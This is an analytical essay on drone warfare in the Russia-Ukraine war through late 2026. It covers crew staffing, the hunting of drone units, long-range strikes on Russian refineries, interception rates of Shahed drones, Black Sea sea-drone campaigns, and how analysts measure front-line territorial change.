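Russia can buy Chinese parts directly, but it also needs Western electronics. Skibitskyi said most critical components in Russia's precision weapons come from abroad, including from American and European companies, and that Russia gets them indirectly. The Nvidia computers that investigators found in the drones at Zaporizhzhia fit his account. He also said that Russia punishes officials and manufacturers who miss production targets, and that Ukrainian strikes on Russian factories have stopped output of some weapons and parts. As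 an officer in the service that helps plan such strikes, he had an interest in saying they worked.

An army with plenty of drones and pilots can still be unable to use them at long range if it loses its satellite links. Ukraine also depends on foreign suppliers for these links, and home production can't easily replace them. In late November 2026, unexplained restrictions on Starshield, the government version of Starlink, threatened Ukraine's mid-range strikes in occupied territory, according to the Kyiv Independent's *'Over 30 killed' — Ukraine hits Russia's elite 'Rubicon' drone unit base*.

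### People per strike

The Unmanned Systems Forces make up about 2.5 per cent of Ukraine's army. If the army has 900,000 active personnel, the estimate Világgazdaság uses, the branch has about 22,500 people. From September to November 2026 it flew 435,700 strike missions and 274,850 reconnaissance missions. The last column of the table shows 22,500 divided by each daily total.

| September–November 2026 | Total | Per day | People in the branch for each one per day |
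|---|---|---|---|
| All missions | 710,564 | 7,808 | 2.9 |
| Strike missions | 435,700 | 4,788 | 4.7 |
| Targets hit | 188,145 | 2,068 | 10.9 |
| Russians killed or wounded | 50,289 | 553 | 41 |

Each hit therefore took about 11 days of one person's service, and each Russian casualty about 41. The estimate includes headquarters staff, mechanics, trainees and people on leave because the branch couldn't operate without them. It leaves out civilian workers and the other soldiers who guard and supply the crews. It could also be far off if the branch grew after commentators began quoting the 2.5 per cent figure. Ordinary brigades may need more people per hit, since this branch has some of the best crews in the army.

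The branch spent 4.7 days of service on each strike mission, much more labour than assembling a drone takes. If one worker needs half a day to assemble and test an FPV drone, each mission took more than nine times as much. A fully automated assembly line would therefore save much less labour than software that let each crew fly twice as many missions. This comparison leaves out the workers who make motors, batteries and chips, whose hours nobody has published.

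The branch hit 43 targets for every 100 strike missions, the same rate as Jajcay's team, although heavy bombers can hit several targets in one mission. Brovdi gave the average cost of killing or wounding one Russian as 1,050 dollars, which comes to about 53 million dollars for the autumn, or about 120 dollars for each of the 435,700 strike missions. That is less than the price of one FPV drone, so his figure must leave out much of what the branch spent, probably including the drones it used against vehicles and equipment, and almost certainly including pay.

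In June Radio Svoboda put the branch's share of all hits at 35 per cent. By autumn its share of drone strikes was probably closer to a quarter, since it averaged about 62,700 hits a month and all Ukrainian drones together made 257,000 verified strikes in October. Its share of casualties was larger. In September it claimed to have killed or wounded 13,468 Russians, 41 per cent of those the ministry credited to drones. Units elsewhere in the army were flying many more drones by then, and they may have hit more equipment and fewer soldiers. Brovdi told The Telegraph that 95 per cent of his branch's effort goes to the front, according to LB.ua.

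Russia formed its own unmanned systems branch in late 2025. Ukrainska Pravda reported in 2026 that Russia planned to expand it to 165,000 people, about seven times the size of Ukraine's. Many Ukrainian drone crews belong to ordinary brigades, so Russia would not necessarily have seven times as many crews. The core of the Russian branch is Rubikon, which Defence Minister Andrei Belousov founded in August 2024 to combine research, purchasing, training and combat. It grew from 1,450 people in 2025 to about 5,000 in 2026, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026). Rob Lee and Dmytro Putiata write there that the rapid growth lowered the quality of recruits and strained the support of units at the front. Russia could build drones faster than it could train good people to fly and support them. Dowling's *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia’s Drone Centralization*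 describes the same effort to multiply elite units under a central command.

### Hunting the crews

Skilled crews are harder to replace than drones, so both armies hunt them. Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian forces strike elite Russian 'Rubicon' drone unit in occupied territory* (2026) reports that Rubikon specialises in hunting crews and attacking supply routes, and has detachments of several hundred people. A Ukrainian journalist who has spent long periods at the front said that Rubikon finds crews by intercepting their radio signals and then strikes their positions, sometimes with glide bombs. His account is second-hand, from Alo's *Isplivali detalji o tajanstvenoj jedinici koja seje smrt na frontu u Ukrajini*, a Serbian summary of a video interview. It is consistent with Molloy's report that Ukrainian crews place their antennas well away from themselves.

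In Forces News' *Stop the over-reliance on drones to win future battles*, Justin Bronk of RUSI said that more Ukrainian drone operators died in the summer of 2025 because Russia was targeting their concealed positions. He partly blamed Ukraine's own strategy, saying that the more Ukraine relied on drones, the more Russia invested in countering them and killing their operators. The article gives no death figures.

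Brovdi published the first figures for his branch in December 2026, when he reported 82 soldiers killed over the autumn. At that rate about 1.5 per cent of the branch would die in a year. He didn't report how many were wounded, and he released the figures while denying rumours that he would resign, which gave him a reason to present the season well. The branch's losses are also a poor guide to losses among drone crews in ordinary brigades, who may have worse shelters and older equipment.

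Ukraine targeted Rubikon in Operation Vivaldi. According to Zoria (2026), in *Russia’s Rubicon hunts Ukrainian drone pilots*, Biletskyi said that his corps used drones without limit on every Rubikon position it found and that Rubikon's morale fell sharply. His corps announced on 18 September that Russia had withdrawn Rubikon from the northern Donetsk region after heavy losses. If so, the operation removed a dangerous unit from that part of the front, though Russia could send its crews elsewhere.

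In November Ukrainian forces struck Rubikon farther behind the front. On the 7th they hit a base in Berdiansk, 107 km behind the front, and said the strike had killed instructors who trained new operators. *Ukraine says it struck four Russian drone control posts in a day* (Vivdych, 2026) reported strikes on three further control posts, one of them in Russia's Bryansk region. A strike announced on 20 November hit living quarters and workshops in the Russian town of Rylsk, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian forces strike Russian elite 'Rubicon' drone unit deployment site*. On 28 November, Ukraine's Southern Forces announced another attack in Berdiansk and said it might have killed over 30 people and injured up to 70. The Kyiv Independent couldn't verify either toll. If the numbers are right, the strike killed or injured about 2 per cent of Rubikon.

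Ukraine's General Staff said each disabled control point means fewer Russian drones over Ukrainian positions and roads. That is plausible, but the General Staff gave no drone counts from before and after a strike. A crew that loses its post can set up another. Losing instructors probably does more lasting harm, especially to a unit that already struggles to find good recruits.

### The argument for a human core

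*Ghost in the Machine* would lead one to expect the strikes on crews, workshops and training bases. The essay rejects the assumption that the United States can win wars with more machines and fewer people. It draws its evidence from history, organised around fear, honour and interest, the three motives for war that Thucydides gives.

According to this argument, machines have no aims except those people give them, so a war ends only when people on one side accept terms. Governments accept terms when their people suffer, and rarely because they have lost equipment, so killing people will remain the object of war. An enemy who can't reach the soldiers will attack the operators, engineers and factory workers behind the weapons. When two sides of similar technical strength fight for survival, each answers the other's escalation until both need large numbers of people.

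Some of the essay's examples are strong. General Matthew Ridgway, who had commanded in Korea, warned in 1954 that air and naval power alone couldn't win a war. In July 2024 American and German intelligence agencies foiled a Russian plot to kill Armin Papperger, the head of a German arms company that supplies Ukraine. The essay also cites a 2017 prediction that the US military would have more combat robots than soldiers by 2025, but the United States had 1.28 million active troops in 2024, and its main programme for buying drones in bulk aimed at tens of thousands.

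The essay doesn't count the people an unmanned force needs, and people operated the weapons in all its historical cases. The Korean War showed that bombers and ships couldn't hold ground in the 1950s, but it doesn't settle whether robots could do so later. The essay also combines a claim about the purpose of war with a claim about labour. It argues that people will always decide what a war is for, at least in wars "governed by humans". That could be true even if people do less and less of the work.

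The counterargument to the claim about labour is that software and factories are removing people one step at a time. According to CSIS, the central goal of Ukraine's military is to replace soldiers in direct combat with autonomous systems. Thomas reports that Fedorov called for an "Army of Robots" in September 2026. Bondar writes that AI does 99 per cent of the work people once did in some kinds of intelligence analysis, such as searching sound and text. She also found that self-guiding drones often need one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine.

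Bondar's figure for attempts matters for staffing because fewer launches mean less work for assemblers, drivers and technicians. In the illustrative attack chain, terminal guidance cuts the drones needed per hit from 3.7 to 1.9, which roughly halves the labour at every earlier step. Bondar's reduction is larger because she starts from a much lower hit rate for ordinary drones.

The drone forces have still grown. Armies used the savings to make more attacks, and Rubikon more than tripled in size. This doesn't refute the reply, which is about the number of people needed for each strike, and nobody has published that number over time. The best hint is that the casualties claimed by Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces rose by 49 per cent between September and November. The branch is unlikely to have grown that fast, so each member probably inflicted more casualties. But two-thirds of the autumn's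 casualties occurred in two sectors of the front, and heavier Russian assaults there could explain the rise even if the software didn't improve.

### What machines had taken over by late 2026

| Step | People who do it | What was automated |
|---|---|---|
| Making parts | Factory workers | Much of the work on chips and battery cells, with people running the lines |
| Assembling and testing the drone | Assemblers, test pilots | Little; mostly manual work |
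| Carrying it to the crew | Drivers, soldiers on foot | Remotely steered robots on some routes, with trials of self-driving |
| Arming and repair | Technicians | Almost nothing |
| Finding a target | Reconnaissance crews, analysts | Software marks likely targets for people to check |
| Flying to the target area | Pilot, navigator | Much of the route for long-range drones, little for ordinary FPV drones |
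| Choosing the target | Pilot or commander | Combat trials only |
| The last stretch | Pilot | In daily use, on a minority of drones |
| Checking the result | Reviewers, analysts | Software sorts recordings, while people still confirm hits |

Software had automated flying and sorting information the most, because a small computer or a server can do those jobs. It had done the least to automate physical work on the drones, such as fitting warheads and replacing burnt-out motors. That work has to be done by hand, and the robots that carry supplies can't do it.

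Assembly happens in workshops away from the fighting, which should make it easier to automate, but the average Ukrainian company made about 25 FPV drones a day in 2025, too few to justify an expensive robot line. Designs also change too often. One of Molloy's interviewees, P33, said drones and the defences against them change every week, and a workshop can switch to a new radio or motor much faster than a robot line can. Larger companies with standard parts would make automation cheaper, and Molloy reports Ukraine's industry has begun to consolidate in this way.

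## Campaign results at long range and at sea

Most Ukrainian and Russian drones fly a few dozen kilometres at most, towards something a crew has just seen. Others fly for hours to refineries, power stations and airfields whose positions were already known, or cross the sea to attack ships. These long-range drones are usually much less likely to reach their targets than FPV drones at the front, but they can do far more damage if they do.

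### Ukraine's strikes on Russia

In *Precise Mass in Action*, an article in the RUSI Journal, Plichta concluded that Ukraine's one-way attack drones severely harmed Russia despite their vulnerability. He studied strikes on Russian military and industrial sites between June 2022 and January 2025, using reports by journalists and independent researchers who had documented the strikes and the damage. He was testing a suggestion from earlier research that such drones were too easy to shoot down to have much effect on a war.

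A summary in Asia Times cites NATO officials, who said in April 2024 that strikes had temporarily halted about 15 per cent of Russia's refining capacity. It also cites independent estimates that damage to oil facilities from late 2024 to early 2025 could have cost Russia over 700 million dollars. Russia also had to move air defences, and in early 2023 it put Pantsir systems, which combine guns and short-range missiles, on Moscow rooftops.

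Plichta's sources record damage better than failure. News outlets report a burning refinery but usually not a drone that crashes in a forest, so press reports can't establish how many drones Ukraine used for each success.

RUSI's *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025) gives an estimate, based on interviews with Ukrainian officers and on Ukrainian military data. When Ukraine sends 100 to 150 drones at a well-defended target, about 10 get there. Each drone costs 20,000 to 80,000 dollars, so the cost per arrival is between

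100 × 20,000 / 10 = 200,000 dollars

and

150 × 80,000 / 10 = 1.2 million dollars.

Even when Ukrainian drones hit their targets, their small warheads often do negligible damage that Russia quickly repairs. Across the campaign, fewer than 10 per cent of Ukrainian munitions reached a target. These numbers come only from the Ukrainian side, but its officers have little reason to understate their results unless they hope to get better missiles by doing so.

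Whether such a raid is worth its price depends on the target. Let c be the price of a drone, p the chance that it arrives and v the average damage from one arrival. The damage exceeds the cost of the drones when

p × v > c.

If a drone costs 50,000 dollars and has an 8 per cent chance of arriving, each one that arrives has to do more than 625,000 dollars' worth of damage to exceed the cost of the drones launched. At an undefended site where half the drones arrive, the threshold falls to 100,000 dollars. Russia is too large to defend every site, and RUSI's researchers found that Ukraine had become good at choosing sites without air defences. It also preferred sites with flammable or sensitive materials, where a small explosion could start a large fire. On 29 April 2026, drones hit an oil pumping station near Perm, 1,500 km from Ukraine, and six of its ten storage tanks burned down, according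 to the Kyiv Independent.

The formula leaves out two benefits to Ukraine. Russia was firing air defence missiles, mostly from older and short-range systems such as Pantsir, faster than it could make them. The drones that Russia shoots down can also clear the way for other weapons. To hit hardened targets, Ukraine has often sent over 100 drones along one route to exhaust the defences before launching cruise missiles or larger drones.

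Russian forces have also adapted their defences. Ukraine's GPS-guided rockets, which fly much shorter distances, hit their targets nearly 70 per cent of the time in 2022, about 30 per cent in 2023 and 2024, and often only 8 per cent in 2025. Skilled planning could raise the rate again, but it took more time and put many targets out of reach.

### Russian refining in 2025 and 2026

Russian refineries can process about 6.6 million barrels of crude oil a day but rarely run at full capacity. Between August and October 2025, drone strikes and planned maintenance took 20 per cent of that capacity offline, about 1.3 million barrels a day. Output fell by only about 300,000 barrels a day, according to Business Day's *Russia using spare capacity to counter drone strikes* (2025), a Reuters report. Plants restarted idle units and in most cases repaired damaged ones within weeks. Refining fell by 3 per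 cent over the first ten months of the year, although drones had struck at least 17 major refineries. That autumn CEPA (2025), a Washington think tank, argued that Ukraine needed far more powerful weapons to seriously damage the Russian war effort.

Ukraine sent many more drones in 2026. Russia's defence ministry claimed to have shot down over 122,000 by the end of November, including 15,800 that month, according to Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026). The ministry had claimed 4,379 in December 2025, then a record, according to ABC News' *Russia downs 4,300 Ukrainian drones in December, setting new record, Moscow claims*. Cyprus Mail's *Ukraine launches biggest drone attack on Russia since war began* (2026) reports a claim of 1,336 shot down in the night to 16 November, and Kommersant gives 1,441 for the following night.

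Nobody can calculate an interception rate from these claims because Russia doesn't publish how many drones got through. The total probably also includes many shorter-range drones, since the ministry most often names regions along the border.

ACLED, an organisation that records armed conflicts, counted nearly 500 Ukrainian strikes on targets more than 500 km away by 20 November, more than in the first four years of the invasion combined, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine has expanded its long-range strikes deep inside Russia* (2026).

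MarineLink's *Ukrainian Drone Attacks Halve Russian Oil Refining in November*, another Reuters report, gives estimates from two people in the industry. The table compares them with the 2025 average, which is Business Day's total of 220 million tonnes divided by 304 days. The row for September and October is calculated from the report's statement that November's average was 5 to 10 per cent lower, assuming a November average close to 500,000.

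| Period | Crude oil refined per day (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| January–October 2025 | about 724,000 |
| September–October 2026 | about 525,000–555,000 |
| End of October 2026 | over 700,000 |
| Mid-November 2026 | about 400,000 |
| November 2026, average so far | over 500,000 |

The "halving" is therefore measured from a temporary peak. President Trump had announced an energy ceasefire on 11 October. Neither side acknowledged agreeing to it, but Ukrainian strikes eased for about two weeks and the refineries seem to have recovered much of their output. Fast repairs had limited the damage in 2025, and repairs were just as fast a year later.

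But output in September and October was already about a quarter below the 2025 average. Fakti.bg cites an analysis that puts the fall at around 30 per cent, which would leave output at about 507,000 tonnes a day, close to the November average. The 2026 campaign thus cut output by much more than the 3 per cent of the year before, probably because Russia had run out of spare capacity to replace what the drones damaged. Some of the other figures are less reliable. For example, Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian strikes cut Russia's oil refining capacity by 30%, Reuters reports* gives an earlier estimate that refining had fallen by 200,000 tonnes a day to 700,000, which would mean that Russia's refineries had been running at almost full capacity before the strikes.

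The effect on the war itself is harder to find. Some Russian regions ran short of fuel, and damaged ports limited exports. In April 2026 Russia cut oil production by 300,000 to 400,000 barrels a day, but its oil revenue was still higher than a year earlier because the war in Iran had pushed up prices and Washington had waived some sanctions. Fakti.bg reports no established, lasting limit on Russian military operations. Kyrylo Budanov, who heads Zelensky's office, said that long-range strikes could not win the war alone and worked only together with action at the front. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said that strikes meant to hurt the Russian population had not stopped the Russian offensive.

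### Russia's strikes on Ukraine

Ukraine's air force publishes the number of Russian drones launched and the number it stopped by shooting them down or jamming them. OBOZ.UA, a Ukrainian news site, compiled the monthly totals below, which include decoys. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Month in 2026 | Launched | Stopped | Share stopped | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
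| May | 8,150 | 7,642 | 94% | 508 |
| June | 5,749 | 5,289 | 92% | 460 |
| July | 4,515 | 4,073 | 90% | 442 |
| August | 5,004 | 4,307 | 86% | 697 |
| September | 6,438 | 5,575 | 87% | 863 |
| October | 6,076 | 5,294 | 87% | 782 |
| November | 5,990 | 5,182 | 87% | 808 |

Russia launched about a quarter fewer drones in November than in May, but 59 per cent more got past the defences. The interception rate fell from 94 to 87 per cent, which more than doubled the share that got through. The rate had been lower still in December 2025, when Ukraine stopped nearly 81 per cent of 5,131 drones and almost 1,000 got through.

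The decline in 2026 came as Russia switched to jet-powered Shaheds, which fly much faster. In the week of 22 to 28 November, jets made up nearly 60 per cent of the drones launched, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. Ukraine stopped 77 per cent of the jets and 91 per cent of the other drones, so jets accounted for nearly four-fifths of the drones that got through. If Russia had sent only jets and Ukraine had stopped the same share of them, 23 per cent of the drones would have got through instead of 17 per cent.

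The figures for October conflict. UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) reports that the General Staff counted 6,473 Shahed-type drones and 4,859 destroyed, or 75 per cent. OBOZ.UA gives 87 per cent of a smaller total. Decoys can't explain the gap, because only the smaller total includes them. The General Staff may have left drones that Ukraine jammed but did not destroy out of its count of destroyed drones. Its own figures are consistent with each other if about three in five of the drones were jet-powered, the same proportion as in late November. Its success rates of 89 per cent against ordinary Shaheds and 66 per cent against jet-powered ones would then average 75 per cent.

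Interceptor drones had their best-documented success in the raid of 13 and 14 May, when Russia launched 1,567 drones, the most in any attack up to then. Ukraine said it stopped 1,473. One model, the 2,300-dollar Sting, brought down over 300, which fits Beskrestnov's estimate of about 30 per cent for all interceptors. The attack, which also included 56 missiles, still killed 24 people in Kyiv.

The cheap interceptors have had more difficulty with faster targets. Kyiv Independent's *Russian drones flew nearly half of Earth's circumference over Kyiv* (2026) describes how the Ukrainian outlet Texty reconstructed flight paths from monitoring channels. More than 630 drones flew over the capital between 1 August and 20 October, twice as many as a year earlier, and the average path over the city lengthened from 17 to 30.5 km. By October Ukraine had ordered more than 1,000 new interceptors, and 22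 teams were working on high-speed models, some with small jet engines.

Like Ukraine, Russia can afford a low arrival rate because its drones are cheap. In November 13.5 per cent of them got through. At 35,000 to 70,000 dollars per drone, each arrival cost about 260,000 to 520,000 dollars, which is within the range for Ukrainian drones sent at defended targets. To the extent that Russia launched cheap decoys, the cost per arrival was lower, but the cost per armed warhead that arrived was higher. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* found that one-way attack drones were still the cheapest of Russia's long-range weapons for causing damage.

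Russia also learned to use drones together with missiles. In the first month of the invasion it fired roughly 150 cruise missiles, usually a few at each target, and rarely struck the same place again. In the RUSI study *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026) found that the campaign became more concentrated after October 2022, when Shaheds arrived and one commander took over. About 70 per cent of strikes then targeted the electricity grid, with drones used against substations and missiles reserved for the big power plants.

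By 2026 an average of seven drone strikes followed each missile strike in an area, up from 3.6 in 2024. The drones may hit the same sites again to prevent repairs, or they may arrive later because ground crews need longer to set them up than a bomber needs to release its missiles. The study relies mostly on public reports, which can show the order of strikes but not the planners' reasons. It predicts that Russia will make its drones faster and more expensive, since a weapon that gets through 8 to 10 per cent of the time is of limited use in a short war.

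### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bombers from inside Russia. Its security service, the SBU, had smuggled small quadcopters into the country and hidden them under the roofs of wooden cabins. Lorries carried the cabins near the air bases, and the drivers apparently didn't know what they were hauling. The roofs then opened by remote control to release the drones. Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones, each with its own operator, and took more than 18 months to prepare. The drones struck Olenya in the Arctic, Dyagilevo and Ivanovo in central Russia, and Belaya in Siberia, more than 4,000 km from Ukraine.

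The SBU claimed 41 aircraft hit. US officials told Reuters that about 20 were hit and about 10 of those destroyed, and analysts using satellite images identified roughly a dozen destroyed or damaged. By the American count, Ukraine hit about one aircraft for every six drones and destroyed about one for every twelve. FPV teams at the front achieve a better ratio, though several drones may have struck the same bomber. The low hit rate hardly mattered, because Russia no longer builds the Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers it lost.

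Operators steered the drones over Russian mobile phone networks. According to the SBU, some drones lost the signal, and software then flew them along a planned route to the target and set off the warhead. Nobody has independently established how many did this. The software's job was close to terminal guidance, but over a longer distance, since people had chosen the bases, aircraft and aim points. Human agents had also spent months on preparations such as renting premises and arranging transport.

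Meduza's *How drones change everything and nothing* (2025) argued that the raid demonstrated what soldiers at the front already knew about small drones. The delivery method was new, and it took the drones past every air defence system between the border and the bases. It would be hard to repeat against Russia, which now checks lorries and spreads out its aircraft. RUSI's researchers say much the same of the elaborate raids that have fooled Russian air defences.

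### The Black Sea

Ukraine had almost no navy when the invasion began, and it scuttled its only frigate in the first days to prevent its capture. Russia's Black Sea Fleet blockaded Ukraine's ports and fired cruise missiles at its cities. In April 2022 two Ukrainian Neptune missiles, fired from the shore, sank the fleet's flagship, the cruiser *Moskva*, and Russia began keeping its large ships farther from the Ukrainian coast.

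Sea drones let Ukraine threaten Russian ships beyond the range of its coastal missiles. The boats sit so low in the water that radar has trouble distinguishing them from waves, and operators steer them by satellite link. Several attack together at night to overwhelm the ship's gunners, and operators aim later boats at the holes made by earlier ones. In February and March 2024 Ukraine sank the corvette *Ivanovets*, the landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov* and the patrol ship *Sergei Kotov* this way.

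Ukraine's uncrewed boats made open water dangerous for Russian ships, but it took missiles to threaten them in harbour. In September 2023 Ukraine used British and French cruise missiles against the main base at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, and hit a landing ship and a submarine in dry dock and then the fleet's headquarters. Russia moved most of its larger ships east to Novorossiysk, and Ukraine resumed grain exports by sea without Russian consent. RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms* attributes Ukraine's success to uncrewed boats, deception and persistence, but missiles also contributed.

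The price of attacks at sea compares well with that of strikes on land. At 300,000 dollars a boat, the attack on the *Merkury* near Benghazi cost between 2.1 and 4.2 million dollars, depending on whose count of the boats is right. Ukraine can spend that much on a single salvo of long-range drones, most of which never reach their targets. Libyan authorities said two Libyan servicemen later died of wounds from the Benghazi attack, so carrying the campaign into foreign ports also does harm that these prices leave out.

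Russia adapted by keeping its ships in harbour behind barriers and attacking Ukraine's drone boats with helicopters, aircraft and small drones. Ukraine responded by arming some of the boats with anti-aircraft missiles, which it said shot down a helicopter in December 2024 and two fighter jets in May 2025. The Russian fleet still launches cruise missiles from the eastern Black Sea, beyond the reach of Ukraine's coastal guns and most of its missiles. The fleet can no longer freely blockade Ukraine or threaten landings, but Ukraine has not retaken Crimea.

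### Warning, layers and the value of targets

Distance gives the defender time. A drone that flies at 180 km an hour needs more than five hours to cover 1,000 km, and every radar, jammer and gun crew along the way has a chance to stop it. If the drone has to pass three layers of defence, and each stops 55 per cent of what reaches it, the share that gets through is

0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.09,

which is about what RUSI found for defended targets in Russia. With one layer fewer, the share more than doubles to 20 per cent. That is why an investigator at the Centre for Information Resilience told the Kyiv Independent that Russia's losses of air defence systems could lead to a "cascading failure", in which each loss makes the next raid easier. The effect also works in the other direction. Bronk said in RUSI's *How Ukraine's new drone tactics are causing chaos for the Russian army* (2026) that deep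 strikes forced Russia to disperse its air defences away from the front, which made room for more mid-range attacks.

Spiderweb avoided the layers of air defense by launching its drones minutes from their targets. FPV crews also launch close to their targets, and a soldier under attack may have only seconds to react. FPV drones hit far more often than long-range drones do, but most of their targets are worth much less than a refinery or a ship.

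Russia has 35 major refineries and can't protect them all, but with so many, the damage stays small until drones disable many of them at once, faster than crews can repair them. The Black Sea Fleet has far fewer ships, and Russia couldn't bring in large replacements after Turkey closed the straits to the warring countries' warships in 2022. Ukraine could therefore push the fleet back with a handful of sinkings, while its refinery campaign needed thousands of drones a month, and repairs undid some of the damage whenever it paused.

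## Front-line movement, earlier wars and exercises

Ukraine pushed the Black Sea Fleet back by sinking a handful of ships, but on land an army has to take ground and keep troops on it. The weapon that causes the most casualties doesn't always help an army do this. In the First World War, shells and mortar bombs caused nearly 60 per cent of British wounds, yet the Western Front hardly moved between the end of 1914 and the spring of 1918. Drones now cause most of the casualties in Ukraine, and maps of the front show how much this has helped either side gain territory.

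### How analysts draw the line

According to its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment*, ISW uses only public information, including satellite images and official statements, and the US military's standard definitions of terms such as control. The newest evidence is often a drone video of soldiers that one side posts on Telegram. Analysts match the roads, trees and ruins in the video to a place on the map. An advance that nobody films can therefore stay off the map for days. Maps of the same town also differ, as the Kyiv Independent showed in 2025 by comparing maps of Pokrovsk from Ukraine's General Staff, the Ukrainian project DeepState and the Finnish Black Bird Group.

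A Russian soldier hiding in a cellar behind Ukrainian positions doesn't control the village, so ISW maps such places separately as infiltrations. In an August video (ISW, 2026), George Barros said Russia was using infiltration to make it look as if it was advancing rapidly when it was barely advancing.

Counts of Russian territorial gains in 2025 depend heavily on the definition used. LaPresse's *Russia occupied over 4300 km² in 2025* (2026) gives DeepState's total, and RBC-Ukraine gives ISW's. Hvylya's *Russia seized 1,780 square miles in 2025 and is still losing strategically*, which summarises an article by the American analyst Michael Kofman, gives the Black Bird Group's. AFP's count, in The Moscow Times' *Russian army makes biggest territorial gains in 2025 since first year* (2026), also includes areas that Moscow claims.

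| Who counted | Russian gains in 2025 (sq km) | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepState | 4,336 | Ukraine |
| Black Bird Group | about 4,600 | Ukraine |
| ISW | 4,831 | Ukraine |
| Black Bird Group | about 5,000 | Ukraine and Russia's Kursk region |
| ISW | about 5,300 | Ukraine and Kursk |
| AFP | over 5,600 | Includes Russian claims |
| Russia's defence minister | 6,000 | Russian claim, made in mid-December |

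ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 17, 2025* (2025) put the count at 4,699 when the minister made his claim. The Russian figure was 28 per cent higher.

Kursk probably also explains why ISW has two totals for 2024. It now gives 3,604 square kilometres, but its *Russia Has Failed to Break Ukraine* gave 4,168. The Black Bird Group's totals for that year are similar, at about 3,500 without Kursk and 4,200 with it.

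### Ground gained and lost since 2023

| Period | Russia's net gain in Ukraine (sq km) |
|---|---|
| 2023, from 24 February | at most about 1,650 |
| 2024 | 3,604 |
| 2025 | 4,831 |
| January–November 2026 | about 140 |

The figure for 2023, about 1,650 square kilometres, is only an upper limit. Kyiv Post's *Russian Gains in 4th Year of Ukraine War Exceeded Previous 2 Years* reports an AFP calculation that Russia took 4,524 square kilometres in the year from 24 February 2025, plus 731 that it claimed without confirmation, and that this was more than in the previous two years combined. The limit is the sum of those two figures, 5,255, minus ISW's total for 2024.

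Russia advanced faster in 2025 than in 2024, even though drones were causing a growing share of casualties. Russian casualties per square kilometre gained also fell, from about 104 in 2024 to 78 in 2025 by ISW's calculation, which apparently includes Kursk in both years. UNN's *Russia accelerated its offensive in Ukraine in 2025* reports ISW's view that a new Russian method, based on a long air campaign against supply routes, contributed to the speed. The pace was uneven, at 8.8 square kilometres a day in October and 21 in November.

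Russia's advance was slow even at its fastest since 2022. By the end of 2025 Russia held nearly 78 per cent of the Donetsk region, ten percentage points more than a year earlier, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia captured over 4,300 square kilometers of Ukraine in 2025*. At that pace, it would need over two more years to take the rest of the region. Kofman described the situation in February 2026 as a strategic impasse for Moscow.

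The advance then almost stopped. AFP's average of 10.5 square kilometres a month since May accounts for about 75 of the 140 square kilometres gained in 2026, which leaves roughly 65 for January to April.

These net figures are small because Russian gains and losses largely offset each other. Critical Threats Project's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026) reports that Russian forces took or consolidated 140 square kilometres in October and lost 167. In November they gained 60 in the Kharkiv region and 80 around Donetsk, but lost 40 around Dnipro and 60 around Sumy.

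Infiltrations also help explain the mismatch in ISW's November totals. According to Fakty ICTV, Russian presence covered 232.25 square kilometres when ISW added infiltrated areas. Subtracting the 214.21 square kilometres that Ukrainian forces freed or cleared leaves 18.04, close to the reported net gain of 19.89. Ukraine's total therefore probably includes nearly 40 square kilometres that Russian soldiers had entered but never controlled.

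Ukraine's largest claims for 2026 need the same caution. President Zelensky said that airborne assault troops had retaken 875 square kilometres and 37 settlements around Oleksandrivka since January, according to Infobae's *Rusia tuvo un avance mínimo en Ucrania durante noviembre y perdió terreno* (2026). ISW credits a series of counterattacks called Bear Trap with more than 204 square kilometres near Velykyi Burluk, in the Kharkiv region, and Biletskyi claimed about 277 for Operation Vivaldi. Together these total about 1,360 square kilometres. For Russia still to have a net gain of 140, it must have taken about 1,500 elsewhere, or 136 a month, which is close to its gross gain in October. The claims are therefore possible, though some of the retaken land may have held only infiltrators.

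### Why the kill zone slows both armies

By early 2026 the kill zone was 15 to 20 kilometres deep, according to *Russia's war is getting cheaper*, a Euromaidan Press analysis by hybrid warfare researcher Hans Petter Midttun. According to Watling's October 2025 study for RUSI, Ukraine can systematically target Russian forces in a belt about 30 kilometres deep. But in Ukrainian army statistics that Watling reviewed, most FPV kills were within 3 kilometres either side of Ukraine's forward positions.

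Depth matters because every supply trip has to cross it. If a truck has a chance q of being hit on each kilometre, its chance of getting through d kilometres is

(1 − q)^d.

If q is 3 per cent, 86 per cent of trucks get through a belt 5 kilometres deep, but only 54 per cent get through one 20 kilometres deep, and only 30 per cent survive the round trip. An army supplying troops across the deeper belt would need to send almost two trucks for every load delivered. The 3 per cent is illustrative, and the real danger varies by hour and road.

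Massing troops doesn't solve the problem, because drone crews far to either side can join in. A crew 10 kilometres behind the line, flying drones with a range of 20 kilometres, can reach

2 × √(20² − 10²) ≈ 35 kilometres

of front. An attack 2 kilometres wide may therefore face every crew along 35 kilometres. Watling writes that a concentrated force once met an isolated enemy, but now meets one that can concentrate its fire just as quickly.

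Attackers also cannot escape the kill zone by moving forward, because the defending drone crews pull back and keep flying while the attackers' supply route gets longer. Watling explains that attackers outrun their supplies and lose momentum, which gives the defenders time to rebuild their line. The defenders lose trucks and stretcher teams too, but they need to move less, so the kill zone hurts the advancing army more. For most of 2024 and 2025 that was Russia. Ukraine faced the same problem in Operation Vivaldi, which is why it put so much effort into targeting Russian drone crews before sending in armour.

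The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence agency, argues that drones forced both armies to replace massed attacks with groups of a few people, which made the war more active at the tactical level but a strategic breakthrough less likely. A few soldiers can slip into a village but can't advance 50 kilometres beyond it. In January 2026 the bureau rated the probability of strategic change on the front over the next six months as very low, and none came.

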